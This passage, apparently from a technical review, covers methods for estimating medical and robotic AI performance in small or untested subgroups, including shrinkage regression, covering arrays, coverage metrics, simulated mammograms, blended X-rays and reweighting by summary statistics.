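Σ (n_a / σ²) × (estimate_a − Z_a)² + λ × Σ |term_j|

The first part measures how far the estimates are from the plain results, with more weight on larger groups. The second part is a penalty on the size of the terms, known as a *lasso*, which sets many of them to exactly zero. When λ is zero, there is no penalty and each estimate equals the group's plain result. When λ is very large, every group gets the same estimate. At values in between, a trait's term can use data from every group that shares the trait, while a group's own term is nonzero only if it improves the fit to that group's cases enough to outweigh the penalty.

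Herlihy and colleagues set λ by tenfold cross-validation. They divide the data into ten parts, fit the model on nine, measure its error on the tenth, and repeat until each part has been used for testing. They keep the λ with the lowest error.

Ordinary confidence intervals are too narrow for lasso estimates, because the penalty pulls the estimates away from the values that best fit the data. The researchers therefore use the lasso to select which terms to keep, then fit a second regression that penalises only the terms the lasso dropped. They repeat both steps on many artificial data sets, built by reshuffling the errors of the fit, to see how much the estimates vary.

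A separate goodness-of-fit test can check whether harms from individual traits add up. It compares a model that has only the individual traits with one that also has their interactions, both fitted without a lasso. If the second fits much better than chance would explain, the separate effects don't fully account for the combinations. Small samples make interactions hard to detect. In a balanced study of two factors with two levels each, the standard error of an interaction is twice that of a separate effect averaged over the other factor. Detecting an interaction therefore takes about four times as many cases as detecting a separate effect of the same size.

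### Results on hospital records and speech

The main test of the method used records of diabetes patients from 130 US hospitals. Herlihy and colleagues trained a simple model on a quarter of the records to predict readmission within 30 days. They treated its performance on the other 73,988 admissions as the true performance for each group, then tried to estimate it from samples of 5,000 of those admissions. In such a sample, eight of the 32 groups had fewer than 10 cases, and nearly half had fewer than 25. The sample contained 2,689 women, including 620 over 80, but only six Hispanic women over 80.

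Across 20 samples and six performance measures, structured regression was much more accurate than the plain group results, especially in groups of 25 or fewer. Its intervals contained the true value about as often as intended and were up to 20% narrower than standard intervals.

Two older methods, the James–Stein and empirical Bayes estimators, did about as well as structured regression. Both pull each group's result towards an overall average, and empirical Bayes pulls harder when the group is small. Structured regression was slightly better than empirical Bayes on small groups and slightly worse on large ones. Since the older methods came so close without any terms for race, age or sex, much of the gain on these data must come from reducing noise. The trial shows that pooling helps, but it is only weak evidence that separate effects predict the differences between groups.

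Structured regression also beat *model-based metrics*, a method from Apple (Miller, Gatys and colleagues, 2021) that models the scores a program gives to sick and healthy patients in each group. For example, it might assume that the scores in each class follow a normal curve whose centre depends on age, sex and other traits. The fitted curves can then be used to calculate the AUC, the rate of false alarms or the share of alerts that are correct. A score contains more information than a yes-or-no result, and the same curves work for every cut-off. Modelling scores also naturally handles the faint tumour that two small reductions together push below the cut-off.

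The two papers differ on how well this works. Miller and colleagues found their method consistently more accurate than plain results in small groups, including on the same diabetes records. Herlihy and colleagues found it much less accurate than structured regression, with intervals that missed the true value too often. The version Herlihy and colleagues tested had terms for individual traits but none for full combinations of race, age and sex, whereas Miller and colleagues tried a range of models, some with pairwise terms. A poor choice of curves may therefore explain part of the difference. Miller and colleagues recommend comparing the fitted model with a flexible curve drawn separately for each group, and returning to the plain results if no model passes this check.

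The goodness-of-fit tests on the diabetes data were less informative than the accuracy results. Race, age and sex helped explain differences in accuracy, in false alarms and in how many patients the model selected. The tests found no differences between groups in AUC, in the share of alerts that were correct or in missed readmissions. Herlihy and colleagues attribute the result for missed readmissions to small samples and do not take it as evidence of equal performance. Missed readmissions correspond to sensitivity, the measure in the worked example, so even 5,000 records can be too few to measure the separate effects a prediction would depend on.

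These tests did not cover interactions among race, age and sex. To test for those, Herlihy and colleagues replaced the model's outputs with artificial ones whose pattern they knew. The test correctly accepted an additive pattern, and it detected an interaction that lowered the average output from 0.32 to 0.05 for middle-aged white patients. Because that interaction was very large and probably in one of the larger groups, the result does not show that the test would detect a modest interaction in a small group. In one case, the test also falsely reported a strong interaction between age and race in data where performance depended only on the number of diagnoses.

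Herlihy and colleagues tested whether the effects of race and gender on speech recognition errors add. The data contained 4,282 short recordings of 105 speakers, transcribed by systems from Google, IBM, Amazon, Microsoft and Apple. Error rates were highest for Black men, followed by Black women, white men and white women. When the researchers treated each recording as separate evidence, they found an interaction between race and gender in addition to their separate effects. After they averaged each speaker's recordings, the separate effects remained but the evidence for an interaction disappeared.

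The second analysis is more trustworthy, because recordings of one person tend to have similar errors and so are not independent evidence. The same problem arises in medical tests that include several images per patient. But with 105 speakers, there are only about 26 per group, so a moderate interaction could have been missed. Herlihy and colleagues conclude that the data support an additive pattern and leave open whether an interaction also exists.

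### Later evidence for separate effects

*SureMap* (Khodak, Mackey and colleagues, 2024), a later method by some of the same researchers, gives stronger support to the additive view. It also builds each group's estimate from a shared level, the effects of individual traits, the effects of pairs of traits, and a remainder for the group. It estimates from the data how large each kind of effect is likely to be. It was more accurate than structured regression on the diabetes records, and on census records that a language model had used to guess people's incomes. On speech recordings, it was about as accurate as the best alternative.

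They then removed the kinds of effect one at a time, using a model that predicts income from census data. Most of the improvement came from the shared level and the individual traits. With limited data, adding effects for pairs of traits made the estimates slightly worse when each state used only its own data, and made no difference when states pooled their data. Interactions may still have existed, since every version kept a separate remainder for each group.

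Khodak and colleagues also studied what happens when several customers test the same model, as hospitals would. One simple rule takes each group's average result across all customers and shifts it up or down to match one customer's overall level. This is the adding rule from the worked example, with the customer as one of the factors. On speech recordings, it was the best of the simple rules except when data were very scarce or fairly plentiful. SureMap did better than this rule. In the income example, pooling results from other states roughly halved the typical error and helped in all but two of 50 states and territories. SureMap needs only each group's average and number of cases, so hospitals could take part without sharing patients' records.

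### Real interactions in small groups

A method that pulls small groups towards a common pattern may erase the failures that testers most want to find. With the other terms held fixed, the lasso penalty reduces a group's own term by λσ²/(2n_a), or to zero if the term is smaller than that. A penalty that takes 3 points off an interaction in a group of 100 cases would take 30 points off the same interaction in a group of 10. If the program were 30 points worse in the smaller group than the separate effects predict, the estimate would show no interaction.

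Khodak and colleagues accept this objection. They warn that their method makes groups look more alike than they are, and that users could become too confident in a model's fairness. They advise examining the confidence intervals as well as the estimates. The unadjusted result would also be little help in so small a group. At a sensitivity of 90%, ten sick patients give a confidence interval of roughly 19 points either way, so an apparent gap of 30 points could be largely noise.

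This reply works better for average error than for the worst case. Cross-validation chooses the λ that does best over all the groups, and that value can be wrong for the one group with a serious interaction. Herlihy and colleagues likewise averaged the reliability of their intervals over all groups, so good overall results could hide poor intervals in an unusual group. *Small Area Bayesian Dynamic Borrowing* (2026) illustrates the drawback of strong pooling in a study of school assessments, where some groups had only about two students per state. Strong pooling made the intervals more reliable but increased the error of the estimates when the borrowed data came from students unlike the group.

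Better information about each group can reduce the problem. *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (Kawano, Li and Parker, 2026) estimated a language model's accuracy on 34 types of task from about 27 questions each. Pulling the results towards a common average barely helped. Also using the share of earlier models that had answered each question correctly, and the way the tasks were grouped into benchmarks, reduced the typical error from 8.2 to 5.9 points. A similar approach in medicine might use image quality or older programs' results on the same cases. The estimate for a small group would then move towards what is expected of similar cases, which is safer than moving towards the average of all patients.

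### Small groups and empty groups

Herlihy and colleagues tested their method on small groups, not empty ones. They sampled every group in proportion to its size and left a measure out of the error calculation when it was undefined for lack of suitable cases. The accuracy they report therefore does not show how well the method would predict a combination with no cases.

The formula does determine what the method would return for an empty group. Such a group has n_a = 0, so it contributes nothing to the fit. Its own term would only add to the penalty, so the lasso would set it to zero. The prediction would then be the constant plus the terms for the individual traits, which is the first of the five rules, slightly shrunken. In the worked example, if the penalty reduced both losses by a quarter and left the reference result at 92%, the prediction would be 81.5% instead of 78%. Any explanatory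 features would have to come from elsewhere, because the method normally calculates them from the group's own cases.

The method therefore cannot account for an interaction in an empty group, because there are no data to estimate the interaction term. Its goodness-of-fit test can show that effects add among the tested combinations, but applying that result to the empty one requires a further assumption. A later section explains when that assumption is justified. Khodak and colleagues do not test it directly either, because they assume that each group has at least one case and judge accuracy only on groups with at least 40 cases in the full data. Kawano and colleagues note that their models could estimate a group with no labelled cases if its other characteristics were available, but they consider it an open question when such estimates are reliable. Answering that question requires experiments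 in which researchers withhold the results for some combinations, predict them and then check the predictions, as in the robot studies described later.

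## The case for testing combinations directly, with real or simulated cases

Results from tested combinations cannot reveal an interaction that occurs only in an untested one. Advocates of direct testing therefore conclude that developers must observe the combinations that matter, using real cases if they can find them and simulated cases if they cannot. The main obstacle is the number of patients needed, which would exceed 1.3 million for all 960 combinations in the earlier example. Software engineers have a similar problem because many programs have far more combinations of settings than anyone could test, so they choose tests that each cover several pairs of settings at once.

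### Covering every pair with few tests

Suppose a program that reads mammograms must work for three age groups, on three scanners, at three kinds of hospital and at three X-ray doses. There are 81 combinations (3 × 3 × 3 × 3), but the nine tests below include every pair of levels.

| Test | Age | Scanner | Hospital | Dose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 50 | A | City | Low |
| 2 | Under 50 | B | Suburban | Standard |
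| 3 | Under 50 | C | Rural | High |
| 4 | 50 to 69 | A | Suburban | High |
| 5 | 50 to 69 | B | Rural | Low |
| 6 | 50 to 69 | C | City | Standard |
| 7 | 70 or over | A | Rural | Standard |
| 8 | 70 or over | B | City | High |
| 9 | 70 or over | C | Suburban | Low |

For example, test 8 combines women aged 70 or over with scanner B, and test 5 combines a rural hospital with a low dose. Nine is the smallest number of tests that could work, because the age groups and scanners alone make nine pairs and each test covers only one.

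Engineers call such a table a *covering array*. They measure its thoroughness by *t-way coverage*, where t is the number of factors considered together. Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, define it as

t-way coverage = sets of t levels that appear in the data / sets of t levels that are possible

The nine tests cover all 2-way combinations, 33% of 3-way combinations (36 of 108) and 11% of 4-way combinations (9 of 81). They include women aged 70 or over with scanner C, scanner C at a rural hospital, and women aged 70 or over at a rural hospital, but no test combines all three. Anyone who relies on the array for that combination is assuming that 3-way interactions are rare.

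The reduction in tests is larger when there are more factors. In *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004) consider a program with 20 inputs that can each take 10 values, giving 10^20 combinations. One tool covers every pair of values in 180 tests, and covering every set of four values would take roughly 20,000. In the best case, the number of tests is v^t, where v is the number of levels per factor and t is the number of factors in each set. Real designs need a small multiple of that. The number of tests therefore grows quickly with v and t, but slowly with the total number of factors.

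With eight patient groups, six devices and 20 sites, testing 160 of the 960 combinations is enough to cover all 328 pairs of group and device, group and site, and device and site. No design could use fewer, since there are 160 pairs of group and site, and each combination covers only one of them.

A software tester can choose any settings, but a hospital can supply only the patients and machines it has. Coverage calculations deal with this by leaving out pairs that cannot occur. That is reasonable for a fixed program, but hospitals buy new scanners, so a test set with complete coverage could have a gap a few months later.

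### How many conditions software failures need

Testing pairs of conditions is a good strategy if few failures need three or more. Kuhn and colleagues give the example of a microwave oven whose controller fails only when the power is on high and the timer is at 20 minutes. Testing every pair of settings would find this failure, but testing power and time separately could miss it.

Some of the evidence comes from *Failure Modes in Medical Device Software*, in which Wallace and Kuhn studied 15 years of recalls over software failures that had caused no death or injury. According to Kuhn and colleagues, 109 of the 342 recalls had enough detail to count the conditions behind the failure. Testing all pairs of settings could have detected 97% of the flaws in this group. Only three of the failures needed more than two conditions, and the most complex needed four.

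Other software shows a similar pattern with more exceptions. In early versions of the Mozilla browser and the Apache web server, one or two conditions triggered more than 70% of the documented failures. Kuhn and colleagues also analysed 329 error reports from a large NASA data system, and no failure in any of the software they reviewed needed more than six conditions. But testing all pairs still missed many bugs in the planning software for NASA's Deep Space 1 probe. It found over 80% of two kinds of flaw but only about half of the bugs in the engine and interfaces.

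*Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, from the US measurement standards agency NIST, calls this pattern the "interaction rule". It advises testing all sets of four to six values when strong assurance is needed, but warns that even this can miss defects.

The 97% figure covers only a third of the recalls. Failures that need several conditions are hard to reproduce and describe, so they may be more common among the 233 recalls that nobody could classify. The recalls also give some support to testing pairs instead of single factors, because failures that needed exactly two conditions made up a larger share of the recalls than of the failures in any development project that Kuhn and colleagues compared.

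### From software faults to error rates

The interaction rule applies to faults that appear whenever their triggering conditions are present, so one test per pair is enough to reveal them. But an AI model with 90% sensitivity misses one cancer in ten even under good conditions, so a single miss in a new combination is weak evidence of a problem. Cody and colleagues also warn that testing each combination once may be inadequate for machine learning.

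In an earlier example, the sensitivity predicted from the separate effects was 83% for older patients on a new scanner, but the true figure was 70%. Even if the 83% had no sampling error, testers would need about 75 sick patients from that combination to have an 80% chance of detecting the shortfall at the usual 5% significance level. Testing all 160 combinations this way would take 12,000 sick patients, or 120,000 patients in all if one in ten has the disease. The covering array would reduce the total to a sixth, about 20,000 patients, but the median test in FDA's device summaries had 300.

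Pooling results can reduce these numbers somewhat. In the 160-combination design, each pair of patient group and device appears in three or four combinations on average, so testers can pool patients from those combinations to estimate the pair's effect. Each pair of patient group and site appears only once, so all its patients must come from that one combination.

A poor result in a covering array also leaves the cause uncertain. If sensitivity were low in test 8 of the table, the cause could be any of its four levels or six pairs of levels. A software engineer can rerun a failed test with one setting changed, whereas a hospital would have to find another group of patients.

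The factors also differ. In ordinary software, the settings a tester varies are usually the ones that trigger the fault. An image model may never receive a patient's age, only the signs of age in the image, and its errors may depend on several of those signs together with the noise of a particular scanner. A tester would see only a higher error rate for older patients on that scanner, which looks like a two-factor interaction even though the fault needs more conditions. Counts of conditions in conventional software are therefore weak evidence of how many factors interact in AI. The mostly physical and industrial experiments that Li and colleagues reviewed are a closer comparison, because many measured outcomes by degree. Three-way interactions were rarer there too.

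### Measuring what the tested data lack

A developer who cannot test every pair can at least list the missing ones. *Set-difference coverage* compares two data sets directly, without counting combinations that occur in neither:

set-difference coverage = sets of t levels in the new data but not in the old data / sets of t levels in the new data

If a hospital's patients and equipment produce 40 pairs of levels and the tested data lack six of them, 15% of the pairs are missing. For Saige-Dx, the mammography program described at the start, a Siemens machine with an earlier exam would be one of the missing pairs.

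Cody and colleagues tested whether this measure can anticipate errors, using training data as the old data. They trained a neural network on 9,000 upright images of handwritten digits and tested it on images rotated by up to 90 degrees. They described each image by four factors, which gave six pairs of factor values per image: the digit, whether its shape has a closed loop, its average brightness, and its region on a map that a second network made by grouping similar images.

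| Rotation | Accuracy | Pairs in the rotated images that the training data lacked | Pairs in the training data that the rotated images lacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | 95% | 7% | 4% |
| 30° | 75% | 5% | 6% |
| 45° | 44% | 10% | 9% |
| 60° | 27% | 7% | 15% |
| 75° | 20% | 7% | 25% |
| 90° | 17% | 9% | 28% |

The share of new pairs missing from the training data hardly changed while accuracy collapsed. A hospital would want to use this measure, but would have received almost the same warning at 15 degrees of rotation as at 75. The reverse measure, the share of training pairs missing from the new data, rose steadily as accuracy fell. Cody and colleagues present this as evidence that coverage is related to error, but they tested only six angles, and anything that increases with rotation would show the same relationship.

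The measure did better at picking out difficult images. At every angle, the network was less accurate on images that contained at least one new pair. Its accuracy was 81% on these images and 96% on the rest at 15 degrees, 18% and 49% at 45 degrees, and 9% and 21% at 90 degrees. But the network also made errors on images with no new pairs. At 30 degrees, only 375 of the 10,000 images contained a new pair, and more than 90% of the errors were in images without one.

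The results also depended on the choice of factors. Without the map region, Cody and colleagues found no relationship between coverage and error, because rotation hardly affects an image's brightness or closed loops. If they had added the angle itself as a factor, every angle would have been a new level and every pair containing it would have been new, whether the rotation was slight or severe. Set-difference coverage likewise records that a scanner is new, but not how different its images are.

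Cody and Freeman's follow-up study, *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics to Anticipate Classification* (2023), tried to find better factors automatically. *Metric learning* transforms the features of a data set so that cases from different classes lie further apart. They applied three versions of it to six public data sets, on subjects including wine, rice and breast cancer. After training simple classifiers, they separated the test cases each classifier got right from those it got wrong, and counted how many of the training data's combinations were missing from each group. They took a larger difference between the two counts as a sign that coverage anticipates error.

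Across 18 comparisons using sets of two, three and four levels, the best version of metric learning increased the difference in 10, made no clear change in five and reduced it in three, all on the rice data.

Much of the difference may come from the size of the sets. A small set of cases contains fewer combinations than a large one, so it will be missing more of the training data's combinations. A classifier that is right 90% of the time has nine times as many successes as errors, so size alone would make the measure differ between them. The results fit this explanation, since the difference grew with accuracy and was close to zero only for a classifier with 48% accuracy, which had about as many errors as successes.

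Cody and Freeman also fitted the transformations to all the data, including the test cases' labels, which a hospital would not have in advance. They split each data set at random, so the test cases came from the same setting as the training cases. Neither study, then, provides good evidence that set-difference coverage can predict how much performance will fall in a new setting. The measure is more useful for listing gaps to investigate.

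Such a list can also help decide which cases an expert should label. In *Active Learning with Combinatorial Coverage*, Katragadda, Cody and colleagues (2023) prioritized cases that had uncertain model predictions and contained many missing combinations. This worked best in six of their trials, while an existing method based on the uncertainty of several models worked best in seven. However, they chose cases for training, and the best cases for finding failures may be different.

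### Bounding failures nobody has seen

Testers could instead draw cases at random from the expected mix of use and estimate the chance that the next case will show a new kind of failure. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) developed a method that sets an upper limit on this chance in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*. The limit falls as testing continues without new kinds of failure, and testers can check it as often as they like and stop when it is low enough. In trials on records of AI coding agents, the method needed about 3,000 sessions on average to show that the chance was below 10%.

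A limit of this kind covers all cases together and gives no figure for a particular combination, so, like a good overall sensitivity, it can hide a rare combination that fails every time. The method lets testers sample some cases more often than they occur in use, but only if they know the ratio of each case's frequency in use to its frequency in the test, and that ratio has an upper bound. The ratio is infinite for a combination that occurs in use but has no chance of entering the test, so the guarantee does not extend to a hospital whose combinations were never available to the testers.

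### Simulated patients

Laboratories can sometimes create a missing combination from stored material. For instance, the team that rescanned lung tumour slides at Mount Sinai could have selected slides from a rare group of patients and scanned them on a new scanner. Repeating X-rays on a new machine would expose patients to more radiation for no medical benefit, but a digital patient can be X-rayed any number of times.

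*Knowledge-based in silico models and dataset for the comparative evaluation of mammography* (Sizikova, Saharkhiz and colleagues, 2023) describes M-SYNTH, a collection of simulated mammograms created at the FDA. The team generated 1,200 digital breasts, 300 in each of four density categories, and compressed them as a mammography machine would. They placed an irregular mass in half of the breasts, then simulated the path of X-rays through the tissue to a detector modelled on a Siemens machine.

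The masses had three sizes and three densities, and the simulated machine used five doses, from 20% to 100% of the recommended level. The largest masses did not fit in the two denser kinds of breast, which left 150 combinations. Each combination has 300 breasts, for a total of about 45,000 images. Generating them took about two weeks on a computing cluster.

Sizikova and colleagues trained neural networks on some of the images to detect masses and tested them on others. The AUC was higher for larger and denser masses. In most comparisons it was lowest in the densest breasts and highest in fatty ones, which agrees with clinical experience. Networks also did best when the training and test breasts had the same density, and did worse as the difference in density grew. The effect of density is not completely isolated, because the denser breasts were also smaller and the two densest categories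 were imaged at a higher X-ray voltage.

Sizikova and colleagues tested only some of the available combinations. They crossed breast density with mass size and with mass density, but always at the full dose. They varied the dose only in fatty breasts with a medium-sized mass, where it made little difference. They report no result for a low dose in dense breasts. An interaction is likely there because dense tissue absorbs more X-rays, so a reduced dose leaves fewer to show the mass. The public collection includes images for that combination, and any developer could test a program on them.

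Each test used 50 images, about half of them with a mass. At an AUC of 0.80, the 95% interval is roughly 0.12 either way. An interaction involves four such AUCs, so its interval would be about twice as wide, although using the same digital breasts in all four tests could narrow it. Such small tests could therefore miss a substantial interaction, but the researchers, unlike a hospital, could generate thousands more cases of any combination.

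They also trained a network on 410 real mammograms and tested it on the simulated ones. Its AUCs were lower, but they changed with breast density, mass size and mass density in much the same way. This suggests that the simulated masses resemble real ones to some extent. The comparison included no real test patients, so it does not show that the network performs as well on a simulated combination as on real patients with that combination. An earlier simulated trial with the same software reproduced the result of a clinical study comparing two kinds of breast imaging, but that was an overall result, not one for a particular combination.

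### Blended X-rays

In *Predicting AI model behavior on unrepresented subgroups*, other FDA researchers (Burgon, Petrick and colleagues, 2023) made artificial test cases by blending chest X-rays from patients of different sexes and races. The blended images imitated combinations of characteristics missing from a COVID-19 model's training data. If the model worked poorly on these images, its confidence should have dropped below its levels for the original groups. It stayed between those levels or differed from them only slightly. But the researchers measured only confidence, so the result doesn't show whether the model's predictions were correct.

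In *Decision region analysis for generalizability of artificial intelligence models*, Burgon, Sahiner and colleagues (2024) checked a revised method against real patients. The method takes three X-rays from patients in the same group and mixes them in many proportions. If the three patients have COVID-19, the researchers measure the share of mixtures that the model classifies as positive. They compare this with the equivalent share for negative patients to see which answer the model tends to give when images are slightly unfamiliar.

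The researchers developed models using only Black and White patients in their 40s and 60s, and withheld all other races and ages. The models classified X-rays by COVID-19 status, sex, race or age group. The mixtures showed that the models tended to predict "negative" in the COVID-19 task, which ordinary testing had not shown. In the groups used in development, the models correctly classified 63.3% of negative patients and 62.4% of positive ones. In the withheld groups, the figures were 75.7% and 57.2%.

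The blended images had therefore correctly indicated the direction of error. The models missed more of the infected patients, but this would not have been visible from the AUC, an overall measure of ranking, which hardly fell. In the sex task, the method indicated a preference for "female", and in the withheld groups the models were right for 91.5% of women and 80.4% of men. In the race and age tasks, the expected preference was small or absent when patients had an unfamiliar value of the other characteristic.

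Burgon and colleagues suggest that the difference may depend on how many of a patient's characteristics were new to the model. Only one was new in the race and age tasks, whereas patients in the COVID-19 and sex tasks could have both a new race and a new age group. Perhaps the models could handle one unfamiliar characteristic but had trouble with two. That would be an interaction, but the comparison is between different tasks, which may themselves explain the difference.

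This check also doesn't test the central case, which is familiar levels in an unfamiliar combination. The training data included patients from all 16 combinations of two sexes, two races, two age groups and COVID-19 status, and every withheld patient had a race or age group absent from the training data. A better test would withhold one of the 16 combinations from training, such as White women in their 60s with COVID-19, and keep the others.

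Even with blending, the researchers had too little data to include the type of X-ray equipment as a factor. Including it would have left fewer than three patients per group in the set they used for making mixtures. The method also does not estimate how far performance will fall.

### Edited camera images

*Predictive Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) produces such an estimate for robots. The researchers wanted to find the conditions in which a robot arm would fail to grasp objects, without setting up each condition in the laboratory. They use an AI image editor to change ordinary images from the robot's cameras, for example by adding a person beside the table or making the light blue. A second AI model rejects edits that do not match the instruction.

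They then pass the edited images through the robot's control program and measure how far its internal representation of each one is from those of familiar images. An image counts as abnormal if this distance exceeds a threshold, which they set so that about 35% of ordinary images exceed it, matching the robot's usual failure rate. The predicted success rate in a new condition is the share of edited images below the threshold, so if 80% are abnormal, the predicted success rate is 20%.

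Majumdar and colleagues checked the predictions against more than 500 real trials, with two control programs and 12 new conditions. The average error was 10 percentage points for one program and 19 for the other. The rank correlation between predicted and actual success was 0.8 and 0.7, where 1 would mean a perfect ordering of the conditions. The method correctly predicted that a change in table height would lower success much more than a person standing nearby. In the real trials, moving the table by a few centimetres cut one program's success rate from about 65% to about 10%.

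Majumdar and colleagues consider an error of 19 points to be roughly within the noise, because each condition had only about 20 trials per program. That seems generous, since chance alone would produce an average error of about 9 points at most with 20 trials. Chance could therefore explain nearly all of the error for the first program but only about half for the second. Image editing was probably not the main cause of the rest. When they replaced the edited images with real ones from the new conditions, the average errors were 20 and 21 points, though these predictions relied on far fewer images.

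The researchers also used the predictions to choose where to collect more training data, adding about an hour's worth in each of the three conditions where the robot was predicted to perform worst. After further training, the robot's success rate in those conditions rose to between two and seven times its earlier level. It also improved in other colours of light and background for which they had collected no new data.

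Each of the 12 conditions involved a single change. The same method could edit an image to show both blue light and a raised table, but the study does not show how accurate a prediction for the pair would be. A later section describes robot trials with several disturbances at once, which could provide real results to check such predictions against.

### Interactions that simulations may omit

A simulation can reveal only the interactions that its image-generation method can produce. M-SYNTH simulates one detector and no hospitals, so testing on it could not reveal a shortcut like the hospital markers in the X-rays that Zech and colleagues studied. Sizikova and colleagues acknowledge that simulated images cover only the variation in the underlying models and may miss variation among real patients.

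This objection is weaker for a simulation based on physics than for one based on image editing. Nobody has to program an interaction between dose and breast density into M-SYNTH, since it would follow from the simulated path of the X-rays. An image editor reproduces a joint effect only if it has learned how the two changes look together. In the robot study, edits to the lighting left the shadows unchanged, so an image that combined new lighting with a new object could show the wrong shadow. Editing also cannot represent a change that is invisible in the camera image, such as a heavier object. Blending is even more limited, because a mixture of three X-rays cannot show a mark that is absent from all three originals.

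When an AI fails on a simulated combination, developers can look for real cases of that combination. The failure may come from a flaw in the simulation, but checking it takes much less work than testing every combination on patients. A good simulated result is less informative, because the simulated images may lack whatever would make the AI fail on real ones.

Developers can judge how far to trust a simulation by comparing its interactions with real ones. Screening archives contain many women with each level of breast density and masses of various sizes. A developer could use an archive and M-SYNTH to measure how density and size interact in their effect on the same program's performance. If the two results disagreed, there would be little reason to trust the simulation's predictions about low doses in dense breasts. Agreement would make those predictions more credible, though they could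 still be wrong if the simulation models dose incorrectly.

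## The case for predicting performance from data about the new setting

Names such as "Siemens scanner" and "rural hospital" are crude descriptions of the data an AI program receives. Two hospitals can run the same scanner at different doses, and a new model of scanner can produce images almost identical to the old one's. Set-difference coverage was similarly crude in the experiment with rotated digits. Some researchers therefore compare the data directly instead. Soon after installing a scanner, a hospital has thousands of images from it. Even if nobody has confirmed the diagnoses yet, developers can see which kinds of case have become more common and how unfamiliar they are to the program.

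### Reweighting the tested cases

Suppose a program makes errors on 5% of patients under 65 and 15% of older patients. In testing, 80% of cases came from younger patients, so its overall error rate was 7%. At a new hospital, 70% of patients are 65 or over. *Reweighting* predicts the error rate there by giving more weight to the kinds of test case that are more common at the new hospital than in the test data, and less weight to those that are rarer.

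| | Under 65 | 65 or over |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tested cases | 80% | 20% |
| Share of cases at the new hospital | 30% | 70% |
| Weight | 0.3 / 0.8 = 0.375 | 0.7 / 0.2 = 3.5 |
| Error rate in testing | 5% | 15% |
| Contribution to the prediction | 0.8 × 0.375 × 5% = 1.5% | 0.2 × 3.5 × 15% = 10.5% |

The predicted error rate is 12%. The general formula is

expected loss in the new setting = average over tested cases of w(x) × loss, where w(x) = p_new(x) / p_tested(x)

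The loss can be any score for how wrong a prediction is. If the loss is 1 for an error and 0 for a correct answer, its average is the error rate.

This prediction is right only if the link between input and label, P(y given x), is the same in both settings. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, also describe the opposite situation, in which a disease becomes more common but patients with it look the same as before, as do healthy patients. The weights must then compare how common each diagnosis is in the two settings, rather than how common each kind of input is.

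Reweighting also makes the estimate noisier. With 1,000 test cases and the weights in the table, 200 older patients account for 70% of the result, so by a standard rule of thumb the estimate is only about as precise as one from 390 unweighted cases.

The patients with labels can be unrepresentative too. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) estimates how well a model built at one US hospital to predict abnormal blood test results would work at three others. A patient has a label only if a doctor ordered the test, and doctors tend to order tests for patients they are worried about. Methods that corrected only for the different mix of patients, or only for the missing labels, could misstate performance when both problems were present.

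### The overlap requirement

Suppose the test data include younger patients on both an old and a new scanner, but older patients only on the old one. If older patients on the new scanner make up 20% of cases at the new hospital, their weight is 0.2 / 0, which is undefined. Software that skips these cases will still produce an estimate, but only for the other 80%.

*Overlap* requires every kind of case in the new setting to also occur in the tested data. The tested data can include kinds of cases that never occur in the new setting, because these get a weight of zero. If cases are described by patient group, device and site, an untested combination violates overlap by definition. A later section explains what limits can still be put on performance without overlap.

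People who favour using data from the new setting can reply that these names are not among the program's inputs. If the new scanner's images of older patients look like images already in the test set, the two sets of images may overlap in everything that affects the program. This is reasonable to hope for when the new scanner differs little from the old one. But overlap is harder to achieve when cases are described in enough detail to capture what affects the program. Twenty yes-or-no features define more than a million kinds of case, and a test set of 5,000 can contain at most 0.5% of them. With only two or three features, overlap is easy to achieve, but the program's accuracy on each kind of case is less likely to be the same at both hospitals.

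### Estimates from summary statistics

Hospitals often cannot share patient records, but many can publish averages, such as the share of patients with high blood pressure. El-Hay and Yanover (2022), in *Estimating Model Performance on External Samples from Their Limited Statistical Characteristics*, developed a form of reweighting that needs only these averages. It looks for weights that make the averages of the tested patients match those of the new site. Many sets of weights usually do this, so the method picks the set closest to equal weights. The solution has the form

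w_i ∝ exp(ν · z_i)

where z_i lists the features of patient i and ν is a list of numbers adjusted until the averages match. The AUC of the weighted patients is then the estimate for the new site.

The site normally gives separate averages for patients with and without the outcome, for example the share with high blood pressure among those who later had a stroke and among those who did not. Someone at the site must therefore already know the outcomes. These averages contain information that unlabelled records lack, which lets the method adjust for some changes in the link between features and outcome.

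El-Hay and Yanover first tested the method on simulated patients. Moving the model to the new site lowered its AUC by about 0.115. The average error of the estimate was 0.011 when the features had similar correlations at both sites, and 0.043 when the correlations differed strongly, a difference that averages of single features do not show.

This is a serious weakness for untested combinations. Suppose a site reports that 30% of its patients are older and 40% are scanned on the new scanner, but doesn't report that 20% are both. The tested data contain no older patients on the new scanner. The method can still match both averages exactly by giving 30% of the weight to older patients on the old scanner, 40% to younger patients on the new one, and 30% to younger patients on the old one. It would then return an estimate with no warning. If the site also reported the 20% figure, no set of weights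 could match it, and the gap would be obvious. El-Hay and Yanover suggest testing the method with statistics about interactions between features, though their own experiments used only single features.

They also tried it on real records. They used data from English patients to estimate the AUCs that models predicting complications of ulcerative colitis, a bowel disease, would have in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. The estimates were much closer to the true values than the English AUC was. The results were less consistent when they used UK primary care records to predict how well stroke risk scores would work in outside databases. For one score, the estimate's confidence interval contained the actual AUC in three of six databases. In two of the others, the estimate was still closer to the actual AUC than the UK AUC was. In the UK records, they counted deaths as well as strokes, because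 strokes may be poorly recorded for patients who die. Some of the error may come from this difference in definition.

A larger benchmark followed in *Estimating model performance on external data sources from their summary statistics* (El-Hay, Reps and Yanover, 2023). It used five US databases of patients taking medication for major depression, ranging from about 206,000 to 3.3 million people. The models predicted whether a patient would have a fracture, a seizure, diarrhoea, insomnia or gastrointestinal bleeding within a year. The researchers trained models on each database and estimated their AUC in the other four, which makes 100 possible estimates for each of two model designs. One used only age and sex, and the other added 84 features from the patient's medical history.

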